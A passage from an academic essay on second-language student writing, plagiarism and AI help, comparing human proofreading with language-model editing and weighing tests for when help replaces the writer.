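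Flowerdew and Li do not call this plagiarism, and argue that the standards of the humanities should not apply to the sciences. Their argument is reasonable when the borrowed words describe a routine procedure, because readers value a scientific article for its results. It is weaker when a long string of copied words interprets somebody's findings. In any case, a misconduct panel with members from across the university may not accept a defence that holds only in chemistry.

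Their study also distinguishes intending to copy from intending to deceive, which people tend to conflate when they accuse a student of plagiarism. These students meant to copy, and would presumably have admitted it, but it does not follow that they meant to deceive. A teacher who establishes that copying was deliberate does not yet know whether the student meant to mislead anyone.

Pecorari concedes that there is very little evidence on how much each cause of textual plagiarism contributes, that researchers have seldom measured how common it is, and that there is little solid evidence about effective teaching. One proposed study would have students write one text without sources and another with them, then compare their copying with their scores on reading and vocabulary tests. The explanations can all apply to one essay. A student may copy a definition because it is hard to reword, a paragraph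 because the deadline is tonight, and a reference because nobody explained secondary citation.

### Which explanations carry over to AI use

Difficulty with the language gives writers almost the same reason to use a language model as it gave them to copy. The scientists Flowerdew and Li studied searched published articles for phrases they could not produce themselves. A language model now supplies such phrases in seconds, usually without copying a long string from anyone. Both kinds of student Pecorari describes could use one too. Students who doubt their own phrasing can ask for a better sentence and judge whether it still means what they intended. Those who did not understand the source can ask for a summary, but would find it hard to tell if the summary is wrong.

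An L2 student might do this without believing that it helps them learn, because finishing an essay by Friday and learning to write are different aims. Roe and colleagues found that their participants had little confidence in the ability of new tools to help learners acquire English writing skills.

Ignorance of the rules carries over too. Alhodithi surveyed 154 undergraduates, all women, on a research-writing course at a Saudi university. Most said they knew how to avoid plagiarism. They then judged a series of situations:

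| Practice | Share who recognised it as plagiarism |
|---|---|
| Copying without citation | 88.3% |
| Submitting AI-generated text | 53.9% |
| Paraphrasing without citation | 53.2% |
| Using a teacher's ideas without citation | 18.2% |
| Reusing one's own earlier work | 16.9% |

The students were about as uncertain about AI text as about uncredited paraphrase, which their teachers have had much longer to explain. The nearly half who did not call AI text plagiarism may still have known that submitting a chatbot's essay was against the rules. Several standard definitions do not count such text as plagiarism either. The survey measured what students recognised as plagiarism and did not cover why any of them had used AI.

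Pecorari's point about hidden conventions also applies to AI use. A student who reads journal articles to learn how researchers work cannot see which sentences a model corrected or wrote, unless the authors say so. The student might guess that everybody uses AI this way or that nobody does, and could not check either guess by reading the articles.

The cultural explanation for copying does not fit AI-generated text well. A student might expect a respected teacher to recognise a classic text, but not a paragraph that was generated at the student's request. It is still worth asking what the student's previous school allowed, and the answer may differ between two schools in the same city.

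AI makes it harder for students to claim that they copied by accident. A student can copy a sentence into their notes and later mistake it for their own, but is unlikely to forget asking Claude for three pages on flood insurance. They may still have believed that the course allowed it, in which case they acted deliberately but honestly, like Flowerdew and Li's scientists.

### Whether AI text can teach what patchwriting teaches

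Howard's defence of patchwriting depends on what the writer does while patchwriting. In the earlier example, a student turned Lind's "even when lenders cut the interest rate" into "even when banks lowered the interest rate". The student had to read the clause, work out that "cut" meant "lowered", and find words that fitted the grammar. The student also made a small mistake, since not every lender is a bank, which a teacher could use to discuss what Lind's study covered.

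A student who accepts a model's paraphrase of Lind may do none of this. The reason for tolerating clumsy work is that the writer is learning from it, so that reason does not automatically apply to polished work if the writer learned nothing from it.

Patchwriting can be mindless too, so the contrast is easy to overstate. Someone with a thesaurus can replace a sentence word by word without understanding it, and the mechanical rewording that Roe and colleagues describe may come close to that. The learning argument is a defence of the effort to understand and reuse academic language, and patchwriting is only moderate evidence that the writer made that effort.

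A student can also make that effort with an AI model. They could write their own paraphrase of Lind first, ask the model for two others and compare all three with the original. If one of the model's versions were the earlier misstatement, "Flooding left farmers unable to afford credit," the student would have to check it against what Lind found to reject it. They might then take a phrase from the other version because it is clearer than their own, much as Chou learned from good models. This could demand more careful reading than swapping synonyms by hand.

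Early research gives this some support. Roe and colleagues mention research that tried ChatGPT as a paraphrasing tutor and found some benefits, but they still consider a teacher's expertise essential because paraphrasing takes knowledge of the subject. A 2025 study cited by Alhodithi found that ChatGPT's feedback improved the writing of English learners in Saudi Arabia, although students and teachers worried about relying on it too much. In both uses the learner still has writing to do, so the results offer little evidence about students who accept a finished paragraph.

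To do the exercise, students also need to understand the original sentence, and some of them can't. A student who copied Lind's wording because they could not follow it will struggle to tell an accurate paraphrase from one that reads well but is wrong, and may choose whichever sounds more academic. For that student, ten minutes discussing Lind's findings with a teacher would be a better start than three more versions of the sentence.

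## Sorting language help by how much it changes the text

Long before ChatGPT, second-language writers asked a friend, a flatmate or a paid stranger to go over an essay before they handed it in. British universities call this proofreading, a word that can cover anything from adding a comma to supplying a new argument. Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master’s essay?*, therefore uses it for any written change that a third party makes to work awaiting assessment. Two students can truthfully say that somebody proofread their essays, or that they used AI "for the English", and have had very different help.

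### Four levels of editing

One scale, from Mossop's handbook for editors, sorts changes into four levels. The examples here use a master's essay by a Chinese student on whether teachers should correct grammar errors.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copyediting | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, format of references | "experiment only focus" becomes "experiment only focuses" |
| Stylistic editing | Wording that was already correct | "more and more" becomes "increasingly" |
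| Structural editing | The order of sentences, paragraphs or sections | The passage on the student's own classes moves ahead of the research |
| Content editing | Facts, claims and arguments | The editor asks why a study needs a random sample |

Kruger and Bevan-Dye (2010) asked South African editors which editing tasks were acceptable on student work. According to Harwood (2023), in *Lecturer, Language Tutor, and Student Perspectives on the Ethics of the Proofreading*, their questionnaire listed 30 copyediting, 12 stylistic, seven structural and 14 content tasks. The editors generally accepted most of the copyediting and stylistic tasks and rejected most of the structural and content tasks.

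The editors disagreed about some changes at every level. In copyediting, they disagreed about correcting the facts in a reference and making sure that every cited work appears in the bibliography. In structural editing, the disputes were over reordering sentences and paragraphs to make the argument logical, and in content editing, over deleting irrelevant material and checking for plagiarism. The editors were most divided over rewriting sections to improve the style. Harwood points out that the questionnaire gave no examples and no indication of how many words a change affected, so one editor may have pictured a clause and another a page.

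These were members of professional associations, but much student proofreading is done by friends and relatives. Kruger and Bevan-Dye later put the same questions to supervisors. Both groups mostly rejected the heavier structural and content changes, but the supervisors were much stricter about copyediting and style. The only changes that both groups accepted were the most basic copyediting tasks.

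The levels also overlap. The Chinese student wrote "effort" where she meant "effect". Correcting this changes only two letters, but an editor has to follow the argument to notice the mistake. In one proofread version, "opinions of the effort" became "opinions of the amount of effort", which is better English but has the wrong meaning.

### Fourteen proofreaders and one essay

That essay comes from Harwood's 2018 experiment. It was 2,511 words long and had received a mark of 50, a bare pass. Harwood paid 14 people £40 each to proofread it in their usual way while explaining aloud what they were doing, and interviewed them afterwards. They could skip 676 words of the essay to save time. They were the sort of people students find for this work, including PhD students, a retired lecturer, a fiction writer and volunteers who helped their friends. Five had learned English as a second language.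 Only one had any training in proofreading, and that was for publishers.

A proofreader called Jackie intervened 472 times, about once every four words. Another proofreader, Moira, intervened 113 times. The difference is larger if we count only changes to the text. Of Moira's interventions, 84 were comments, mostly abbreviations such as "WW" for "wrong word", which left the student to find the right one. The other 29 were changes. All of Jackie's interventions were changes, about 16 times as many as Moira's.

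Jackie made 348 additions, deletions and replacements, and only seven involved more than five words. A proofreader can alter most of the sentences in an essay with such small edits without rewriting a paragraph.

Harwood compares how the proofreaders handled one muddled sentence, in which the student says that on her preparatory English course "error correction became a novel aspect with enormous influence in academic writing". She seems to have meant that error correction was new to her, because exams in China had not included essays. Jackie made 14 changes, and in her version "it became clear that error correction had an enormous influence on academic writing". This reads better but loses the novelty, which was probably the student's point. Helena underlined the sentence without changing it, because she thought it unethical to do the student's work for her. Ana corrected one verb, told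 the student to rewrite the paragraph and suggested describing the teaching context. She changed very little of the wording, but her advice was content editing.

Some proofreaders made the essay worse. The student had distinguished feedback on the most serious errors from feedback on all errors, but Andy and Adrian both lost the distinction when they rewrote the sentence. Linda changed "the experiments these experts employed" to "the experiments these experts have under". Harwood also describes an earlier study by Rebuck (2014) in which one of 11 proofreaders made only four changes, all of them wrong. When interviewed, she was generally positive about her work.

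The essay was weak and left a lot of room for disagreement, so a better one would probably have produced a narrower range. The proofreaders also could not ask the student what she meant, as most of them normally would. Andy called his version a first run-through and would have arranged a long meeting with her. A meeting might have preserved the lost distinction, but Jackie and Moira would still have done different kinds of work on the text.

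### What proofreaders offer and what universities accept

Students can easily buy much more extensive help. Lines (2016), who had run an editing company in Australia, posed as a Saudi PhD student and asked 50 proofreading services whether they would help if the ideas, argument or information in the thesis were wrong. According to Harwood, 44 were willing to do this, which is content editing rather than proofreading. Lines tested what the services would agree to, so the result shows how available this help is but is weak evidence of how many students buy it.

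For the 2023 study, Harwood showed 20 real interventions, mostly from the 2018 experiment and its follow-up, to 32 lecturers, 34 English language tutors and 56 students. They rated their agreement that each one was ethically acceptable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Type of help | Lecturers | Language tutors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor copyediting | 4.02 | 3.76 | 4.01 |
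| Major copyediting | 3.16 | 2.69 | 3.38 |
| Structural editing | 2.47 | 2.46 | 2.99 |
| Content editing | 2.23 | 2.35 | 3.23 |
| Pointing out a problem without correcting it | 3.72 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Noticing an error and saying nothing | 1.81 | 2.19 | 1.88 |

The groups disagree most clearly about content, where the students' average is almost a full point above the others. L1 and L2 students did not differ significantly on any type of help, so the results don't support the idea that L2 students have looser standards.

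The table omits stylistic editing because people's answers to Harwood's two examples of it were too inconsistent to average. The South African editors also disagreed most about this level of editing, and much of what language models change in a text is stylistic.

People gave sensible reasons for accepting minor corrections. The meaning stays the same, the marker can read without distraction, and Microsoft Word already does something similar. But a student called Amir thought it would be wrong for a proofreader to format all 30 references, because that could raise the mark, although formatting one as an example would be fine. Similarly, each of Jackie's 472 changes might pass as minor, but someone who approves of one would not necessarily approve of them all.

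University policies are seldom this detailed. Richards and Harwood (2024), in *Proofreading student writing*, quote the University of Manchester's rule that a proofreader must not change "content or meaning", which leaves a lot open to interpretation. The University of Sheffield does not endorse paid proofreading and tells students they use it at their own risk.

Richards and Harwood propose a form that lecturers would fill in for each piece of work. It lists the types of intervention from lightest to heaviest, with an example of each and a note on how acceptable other people find it, and the lecturer decides which to allow. These decisions go into a written agreement. One advantage is that it does not need shared standards, which Pecorari doubts will emerge. The form still needs extensive testing, and busy lecturers may not want to fill it in. Richards and Harwood suggest that universities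 could adapt it for AI.

### How language models compare with human proofreaders

Professional editing can be fairly heavy too. *Style as a Confound* (2026) draws on 135,389 academic documents by L2 writers, each paired with a native-speaking editor's revision. In a sample of 6,000, the median document had 196 edits, but its length changed by only 6.5 words. The change in word count is therefore a poor measure of how much a text has been edited.

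*Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) uses 656 short argumentative essays by 328 college students from ten parts of Asia. Five professional proofreaders had already edited the essays. ChatGPT-4o and two small models that can run on a personal computer, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, then edited the same originals.

The researchers compared vocabulary and grammar across all the versions. Both the people and the models made neighbouring words fit together more naturally, which is much of what an L2 writer wants from a proofreader. But the models also changed the vocabulary. ChatGPT-4o's versions averaged 20 more distinct words per essay than the originals, while the human versions averaged less than one more. All three models used rarer and more abstract words, added adjectives, and made fairly similar choices.

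Some of these changes affected the meaning. "I often can smell" became "I often catch a whiff", which suggests a fainter smell. "Become the social problem" became "become a significant social problem", which corrects the article but adds a claim about importance. The models also narrowed the gap in word combinations between weaker and stronger writers, so the edited essays could mislead a teacher who uses them to judge students' English.

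The comparison was slightly unfair to the models, and some of the difference may come from the instructions. The human proofreaders were told not to rewrite the essays, add content or change the organisation. The models were told to edit errors and inappropriate wording until the essays were "fully intelligible", but were not told to avoid rewriting.

These models are now old, but newer ones do the same. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, on 4,384 sentences that human experts had corrected as lightly as possible. Prompted only to correct grammar and spelling, the models found many of the errors but also changed a lot of acceptable wording. Often fewer than 45% of a model's changes matched the experts'. Some of the other changes may have been harmless or even improvements,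 but they went beyond the instructions.

The researchers then told the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase. This improved the overall score for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, whose score barely changed. The score penalises unnecessary changes more than missed errors, and the share of real errors the models corrected fell by 6 to 22 percentage points. An L2 writer who wants to keep their own wording may have to accept a few more mistakes.

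More detailed instructions and giving the model several sentences at once both helped. With both changes, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.32 on a separate test, close to the 78.70 scored by the best single model trained specially for light correction. Recent models can evidently edit lightly, but a short request will not reliably get them to do it.

The same thing happens when models correct computer code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that many strong models asked only to fix a bug also changed parts of the program that worked. One version of GPT-5.5 fixed 82% of the programs but made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that two equally capable models may also treat a student's paragraph differently, although prose differs from code.

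### Measuring how much has changed

Counting interventions is awkward because a comma and a nine-word rewrite each count as one. The *edit ratio* measures how much the text changes. It is the number of characters deleted plus the number added, divided by the number in the original, including spaces.

The Chinese student wrote "the Truscott's experiment only focus on one type of feedback", which is 60 characters long. To correct it, an editor deletes "the " (four characters, with the space) and adds "es" to "focus". These edits change six of the 60 characters, a ratio of 0.10.

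Suppose that a model rewrites the phrase as "Truscott's study examined only a single form of feedback". It has deleted "the ", replaced "experiment" with "study examined", and replaced "focus on one type" with "a single form". If each replaced phrase counts in full, the model has deleted 31 characters and added 27, and the ratio is 58 divided by 60, or 0.97. The meaning is nearly the same as in the corrected version, but most of the wording is now the model's. The ratio can exceed 1 because it counts both added and deleted text. Software that matches single letters, such as the "ex" in "experiment" and "examined", would give a lower figure, so ratios are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

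The wording of a request can move the same model a long way along this scale. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, took 450 essays by English learners with nine first languages. They asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, to correct the grammar of each essay, and separately to rewrite it while preserving its meaning and tone. They also had light corrections by human experts. Here is what happened to part of a sentence by a Hindi speaker:

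| Version | Text | Edit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | searches the way how to learn english | – |
| Human expert, light correction | searches for the way to learn English | 0.27 |
| Model asked to correct | searches for ways to learn English | 0.35 |
| Model asked to rewrite | seeks ways to improve their skills | 1.49 |

The model's correction goes slightly beyond grammar, since it changes "the way", which was not wrong. Its rewrite omits learning English from this part of the sentence, although the prompt asked the model to keep the meaning.

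"Improve" is a vaguer request than "correct" or "rewrite" because it doesn't specify how much to change. A model could reasonably respond by fixing the use of "a" and "the", polishing every sentence or rearranging the argument. People have the same difficulty with vague requests. When Jackie's clients asked her to make their writing "sound as English as possible", she considered how she would put it herself.

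A writer who wants only copyediting can ask the model to correct grammar, spelling and punctuation, keep all other wording, and list unclear sentences without changing them. With the last instruction, the model does what Helena and Moira did. Richards and Harwood contrast proofreaders, who may only flag a problem, with AI, which supplies the new text, but a model can also flag problems if the writer asks. The writer should still compare the edited text with the original, since a careful request does not guarantee a light edit.

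### What the edit ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure changes in meaning. The Chinese student concluded, "So Truscott's criticisms of error correction was not supported in this essay." Deleting "not " would reverse her conclusion but give a ratio of only 0.05, half that of the grammar correction above. Moving a paragraph would raise the ratio more than the change warrants, because the paragraph counts once as deleted text and again as added text, although every word in it is still hers.

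The ratio also leaves out advice. Ana told the student to support her view with more arguments, which changes no characters. If the student follows the advice, the new text counts as her own revision. A chatbot that suggests three counterarguments for a student to write up would also have a ratio of zero, despite having contributed to the content.

A fixed limit on the ratio would disadvantage weaker writers. The expert's light correction of the Hindi speaker's phrase scored 0.27, compared with 0.10 for the phrase about Truscott, only because the Hindi speaker's phrase had more errors for its length. Both corrections were copyediting, but a limit of 0.20 would allow only the correction to the phrase about Truscott.

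The ratio is also undefined if there is no English original, so translation needs a different test. A student who drafts in Chinese and asks a model for an English version may have come up with every idea and chosen the order of every sentence, but the draft has no English characters to divide by.

### Whether traces of the first language survive

A reader who doesn't have the original text cannot calculate a ratio, but might look for traces of the writer's first language. These include errors, such as missing articles, and habits that are not errors, such as the Hindi speaker's repeated "As we know". If heavy editing removes such traces, a text that still has them has probably had only light help.

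Uluslu and colleagues tested this by using another model, GPT-4o, to predict each writer's first language. It was right for 88.9% of the original essays and 85.1% of those that human experts had lightly corrected, so its predictions relied on much more than grammar errors. Accuracy fell to 64.9% for essays that GPT-4o mini had corrected and 28.7% for essays it had rewritten.

Published papers are a harder case because their authors are usually proficient and the text has often been edited. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two models to identify authors' language backgrounds from research abstracts, then tested them on 1,200 computational linguistics abstracts. There were eight groups, including American and British English, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

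| Years of publication | First model correct | Second model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The traces had weakened, but mostly before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and the further drop after 2022 was not statistically significant. Utami and Sasano link the earlier decline to better machine translation, which became widely available around 2016, though they say changes in research topics or in authors' exposure to English could also have contributed. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify as before.

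Utami and Sasano also had three models rewrite the abstracts, using prompts that ranged from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. On average across these prompts, the rewriting generally weakened the traces more than the passage of time had. This suggests that many authors in the latest group either did not use a model or used it selectively. The comparison is indirect, because the researchers did not know which authors had used a model and inferred their backgrounds from names and affiliations.

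Traces of an author's first language are weak evidence of how much help the author had with an individual paper. A paper may lack them because the author used a language model, a translation program or a human editor, or because the author writes excellent English. Finding them does not rule out help either, since GPT-4o still identified the first language of more than a quarter of the learners after a full rewrite of their texts.

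## Deciding when help has replaced the writer

Students and teachers often disagree about when help with a text has gone too far. In *'Where's the line?'*, Corbin, Dawson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 students and 12 staff at a large Australian university about using AI in assessed work. Both groups talked about drawing a line but struggled to say where it was. Many of the students had worked out their own ethical rules, so two honest students in one class could be following different rules.

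People usually judge whether help has replaced the writer by one or more of five tests: how much of the text the model changed, who supplied the ideas, who chose the words, whether the writer can explain and defend the result, and whether the model did the part of the work that the teacher is assessing.

Imagine that four L2 students on an economics course each submit a 1,000-word essay on whether governments should subsidise flood insurance for farmers.

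| Case | What happened | Final words supplied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected draft | The student wrote the essay in English and the model corrected the grammar. | 60 (6%) |
| Translated essay | The student wrote the essay in Chinese and the model translated it. | 1,000 (100%) |
| Expanded notes | The student wrote 150 words of notes in English and the model turned them into paragraphs. | At least 850 (85%) |
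| Edited AI draft | The model wrote an essay from the question alone and the student replaced 700 of its words. | 300 (30%) |

### Where each test fails

The amount of AI-generated text is the easiest thing to measure. Writing Commons, an online guide to writing, reports that some teachers ask students to estimate AI's contribution as a percentage. Suppose the economics teacher accepts anything up to half. The corrected draft and the edited AI draft pass, while the translated essay and the expanded notes fail. This is a strange result, because the student who worked out the whole argument in Chinese fails while the student who started with a complete AI-written essay passes. Any limit from 30% to 84% would give the same results.

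A word count also includes edits made for reasons other than improving the essay. Sun (2026), in *Beyond detection*, studied five Chinese students through screen recordings, drafts and interviews. The students adjusted how much they relied on AI according to the risk that a detector would flag their work, and moved text between ChatGPT, Grammarly and their own paraphrasing to reduce that risk. A student could replace 700 words this way without reconsidering any of the essay's claims. Fujieda (2026), in *Human Judgment in AI-Supported Writing*, also stresses the limits of judging writers by their output.

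Asking who supplied the ideas gives better results, because it counts the translated essay as the student's own work and excludes the edited AI draft. But students have always taken ideas from lectures, friends and books, and a contributor to Times Higher Education wonders whether an idea's origin matters if the writer checks it, reworks it and adds to it.

It can also be hard to separate a writer's ideas from the wording. Anson (2022), in *AI-Based Text Generation and the Social Construction of “Fraudulent Authorship”*, gave GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ten fragments about an imaginary survey of children's reading habits, and it turned them into a coherent methods section. All the information was Anson's, because a methods section mostly reports what the researchers did.

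Notes for an argument leave more gaps to fill. Suppose the economics student's notes include "Lind: flooded farmers avoid loans even when cheap" and "insurance better than credit". If the model joins them with "therefore", it adds an inference the student may never have made. The expanded text passes this test only if the student's notes already explain how the points connect.

The third test, who chose the words, is familiar from language teaching. Middlebury's *Academic Honesty/Honor Code* for its schools abroad lets students ask friends or native speakers about a few grammatical problems, but does not let anyone correct or rewrite the work. In research, that rule would disqualify many legitimate authors. In a message to a mailing list, Curry (2025) asks what "personally writing" can mean now that researchers so often write together. The multilingual scholars whom Curry and Theresa Lillis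 studied overwhelmingly co-authored their work, often with several partners.

A student can also choose words without typing them. A student who asks for three versions of a sentence and rejects two because they exaggerate has made a choice, although the model supplied every word. In the edited AI draft, the student may have kept the last 300 words after careful thought or because time ran out, and the finished essay would look the same either way.

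Asking writers to explain and defend their text is a good way to catch students who have not read the essay they submitted. But a student can study a generated essay the night before and answer questions about it convincingly. The student who wrote in Chinese might be able to defend every claim in Chinese but struggle in spoken English. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) recommends live questioning as one way to probe a writer's understanding, but warns against treating a single exchange as conclusive.

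The last test depends on what the teacher is assessing, so it can give different results for the same text. Anson imagines a biology student who carries out an experiment, enters the correct data and has a model write the lab report. One instructor accepts this because the course is about experimental procedure. Another reports the student for misconduct because the course also teaches students to present their findings in coherent prose. The test does not work unless students know what they are being marked on.

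In the table below, the teacher accepts work in which up to half of the words come from a model. The notes already contain a full argument, the editing kept the AI draft's main argument, and all four students understand what they submitted.

| Test | Corrected draft | Translated essay | Expanded notes | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much text came from the model? | Assistance | Substitution | Substitution | Assistance |
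| Who supplied the ideas? | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance | Substitution |
| Who chose the words? | Assistance | Substitution | Substitution | Unclear |
| Can the student defend it? | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance |
| Did the model do the assessed work, in economics? | Assistance | Assistance | Unclear | Substitution |
| Did the model do the assessed work, in an English class? | Substitution | Substitution | Substitution | Substitution |

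In economics, only the corrected draft passes every test. The edited AI draft does best on wording, which is also what a student can most easily change to avoid suspicion. For an economics teacher deciding whether help has replaced the writer, the source of the ideas is a better guide than the number of words.

### Translation, and why "ideas yes, text no" is hard to obey

A teacher who lets students use AI for ideas but not for text would have to reject the translated essay, although every idea in it came from the student. The same rule would let a classmate ask the model for three arguments and write them up in English, even though much of the economics would then come from the model. That is the wrong kind of help to allow if the essay is meant to show that students understand insurance.

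The rule is also hard to follow because a model supplies its ideas in finished English. Suppose a student asks why farmers might refuse cheap loans and gets the answer, "Repeated flooding makes future income too uncertain to borrow against." To follow the rule, the student must express that idea in different words. A learner who knows no other way to say "borrow against" is in the same position as a patchwriter with a difficult source.

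Help with wording can also change an idea. The Chinese phrase *yanjiu faxian*, literally "research finds", does not specify how many studies there were. A model translating it into English might write "a study found" or "studies have found". If the student's only source is Lind, the second translation exaggerates the evidence, so a student who asked only for English now has to check a claim.

In *Agentic and Equitable Educational Development For a Potential Postplagiarism Era*, Bali warns against treating machine translation as neutral. Bali had heard about international students who relied on translated captions in Zoom and reported a teacher for an offensive remark that appeared only in the captions. Bali also objects that users could not ask the software why it chose an interpretation. They can now ask a chatbot, but only if they suspect an error.

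Students used machine translation widely before ChatGPT. High, in *The Challenges and Possibilities of Machine Translation for Transnational Higher Education*, collects several surveys:

| Students surveyed | Reported use of machine translation |
|---|---|
| English majors in Saudi Arabia (2017) | 96.2% used Google Translate |
| Korean undergraduates taking optional English courses (2018) | 85% used it inside and outside class |
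| International students at Nottingham Trent University (2019) | 56% used it at least sometimes |
| Students preparing for a master's degree at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University | Over 75% looked up words and phrases with it daily |

These figures are poor evidence of how many students submitted translated essays, because looking up one word also counts as use. They do suggest that a ban on translation tools would affect most L2 students.

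Universities were slow to say which tools students could use. In *A double-edged sword*, Mundt and Groves compared the use of Google Translate with ideas about plagiarism and argued that universities had a responsibility to give students and staff clear guidance. In *Students' use of digital translation and paraphrasing tools in written assignments*, Dinneen later reviewed academic integrity policies at a group of Australian universities and colleges and found that they did not explicitly cover the translation and paraphrasing tools that students on university-entry English courses were using.

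*The Perils and Potential Benefits of Machine Translation in Transnational Higher Education* lists concerns including stunted language learning, misunderstanding, uncertain authorship and new forms of plagiarism. These problems need different responses. Translating someone else's Chinese article and submitting it is plagiarism, however good the English is. Students who translate their own essays have not plagiarized, but they may have missed the practice the assignment was meant to provide.

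Eaton, Moya Figueroa and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 educators at Canadian universities and colleges, who accepted editing with AI only after students had produced original text and only if the students could judge whether the changes were appropriate. This condition is more useful than "ideas yes, text no". The translated essay meets the first part if the original text can be in Chinese. Whether it meets the second depends on how well the student reads English. Many L2 students read English better than they write it, so they may be able to check a translation they could not have written.

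### Responsibility and authorial warrant

In *Writing in the AI era*, an essay in the Journal of Second Language Writing, Ken Hyland treats a writer's responsibility for claims as more important than the line between assistance and replacement. This responsibility involves more than answering questions after the essay is finished. Hyland thinks L2 writers learn to take it by making decisions, such as how firmly to state a point or how to answer a reader who disagrees. Writers who adopt a model's text wholesale get less practice making those decisions.

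This helps explain why it matters when a student submits a fluent essay without having thought about it, but it does not settle which of the four essays the economics teacher should accept. Students are responsible for anything they submit, including an essay they bought, so being responsible for a text does not make someone its author. Another contributor to Times Higher Education argues that when AI produces content for us, we cannot call the ideas our own but remain responsible for publishing them.

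Mirończuk proposes a more precise requirement for researchers, *authorial warrant*, under which each contributor must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of the work. The requirement applies to individual claims because a collaborative paper may have no single contributor who can defend all of it. For example, a geneticist and a statistician who write a paper together can each defend their own part.

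Mirończuk then distinguishes two ways of delegating work to a model. *Routine delegation*, such as formatting or language editing, usually does not change the substance of the author's judgment. In *cognitive delegation*, the author uses the model's output as a basis for deciding which claims, sources, methods or interpretations to adopt. The same request, such as one for a list of references, can be routine if the researcher assesses each source and does not assume the list is complete, or cognitive if the researcher lets the list determine which studies matter.

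Suppose an economist asks a model why farmers avoid loans after a flood, and it suggests that they no longer trust banks. The economist may use this explanation, but should compare it with others, such as that the farmers lost the property they would have used as collateral. An economist who prefers the first explanation only because the model suggested it isn't justified in claiming it.

Warrant does not require the ability to produce the work from scratch, so an author can have warrant for a translated article without being able to write it in English. For language help, Mirończuk recommends comparing the versions and asking whether the author understands and accepts any change in meaning. An economist who did this could notice that "a study found" had become "studies have found".

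But warrant is only part of responsible authorship, as Mirończuk acknowledges. A student who learned the argument of the edited AI draft thoroughly could defend all its claims, even though the model generated them. Warrant means that someone can answer to readers for the work, but it does not establish who deserves the credit. Mirończuk's proposals for developing and assessing warrant also still need testing.

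### Postplagiarism and its critics

The education researcher Sarah Eaton coined the term *postplagiarism* for a period in which people routinely write with machines. In *Postplagiarism and the Remaking of Education, 2000 to 2050*, Eaton (2026) argues that policing where the human's work ends and the machine's begins may be futile. Eaton expects mixed authorship to become routine through the 2030s, much as calculators and spreadsheets did earlier, and argues that inherited definitions of plagiarism, which were never universal, need rethinking.

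Eaton still expects writers to be honest. They should acknowledge the people they learned from, and although they can hand work to a model, they remain responsible for it.

Responding to an earlier version of these ideas, Bali argued that a blurred line can still exist, and that if nobody separates the human's work from the machine's, it is unclear how a writer could acknowledge what the machine did. Bali also questioned whether using a tool means giving up control, since we would not normally say that using a search engine does. Eaton's answer is that writers remain accountable for the result even if control over the process passes to a machine. This is a reasonable answer about responsibility, but it does not resolve Bali's point about attribution.

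*Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* gives a reason to keep the older concept. It separates rules about plagiarism, which protect honesty about where material came from, from standards of good scholarship, such as checking claims. A student who verifies every sentence of a generated essay meets one of those standards but may still mislead the teacher about who wrote it. The student's claim to have written the essay does not become true because the teacher cannot tell from the finished text which parts were generated.

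Even the educators whom Eaton and colleagues interviewed implicitly rejected having a chatbot draft arguments or prose, though they accepted brainstorming with AI as a starting point. The researchers conclude that valid assessment requires teachers to specify which mental processes must remain human. This is compatible with postplagiarism if teachers set these limits in the task and do not expect to find the boundary between human and AI work in the text. The economics teacher could require students to work out their own argument, in any language.

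### Whether choosing words is part of thinking

The Cairo Review's *Hybrid Writing* raises a stronger objection to letting writers delegate the wording as long as they can answer for it. Drawing on the French critic Roland Barthes, it treats language as the substance of academic writing rather than just a container for ideas. If so, a philosopher who lets a model choose the words has let it do some of the philosophy. The Canadian educators similarly regarded drafting as a uniquely human process that students need to go through themselves.

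Changing the wording of a claim can change the thought. "Cheap credit does not help flooded farmers" is a broader claim than "Cheap credit did not help the farmers Lind surveyed", and "may not help" is more cautious than either. In *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy*, Hyland reviews comparisons of 145 essays by British students with 145 by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT essays contained far fewer words expressing doubt, certainty or attitude. They were generated by an earlier version of ChatGPT from fairly simple prompts, so newer models may write differently. But a student who asks a model to expand notes still needs to check the strength of each claim in the resulting text.

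Some passages take more thought to word than others. A sentence like "We sent out 180 surveys" involves little interpretation, and Anson suggests that many scientists would accept an AI-generated version of it. Anson expects more resistance in literary studies, where even describing the method may involve interpretation.

The objection applies less to the translated essay than to the expanded notes. The student who wrote in Chinese chose the words and had to think about how the sentences fitted together. A novelist remains the author of a book when somebody else translates it, although the translator also makes choices and deserves a mention. The student who wrote notes left the model to turn the argument into full sentences. If people discover gaps in their reasoning by writing sentences, that student missed a chance to find them.

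Two studies that Mirończuk reviews suggest that the order of work matters. In a small study of essay writing, Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who used a language model felt less ownership of their essays and were less able to quote what they had just written. Wong and Qiu found that free use of ChatGPT improved people's performance on a creative problem, but only while they had access to it. Those who came up with their own ideas before using it did best when they later worked alone. Neither study shows how L2 students learn to write, but the findings give some support to trying independently first, as the students did with the corrected draft and the translated essay.

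### Accountability in a journal and in a language class

Savulescu and Schuklenk distinguish new knowledge from human achievement, both of which people value in academic work. They argue that if only knowledge mattered, it would make no difference whether a person or a model had produced it. But to reward people for their achievements, we need to know what they contributed.

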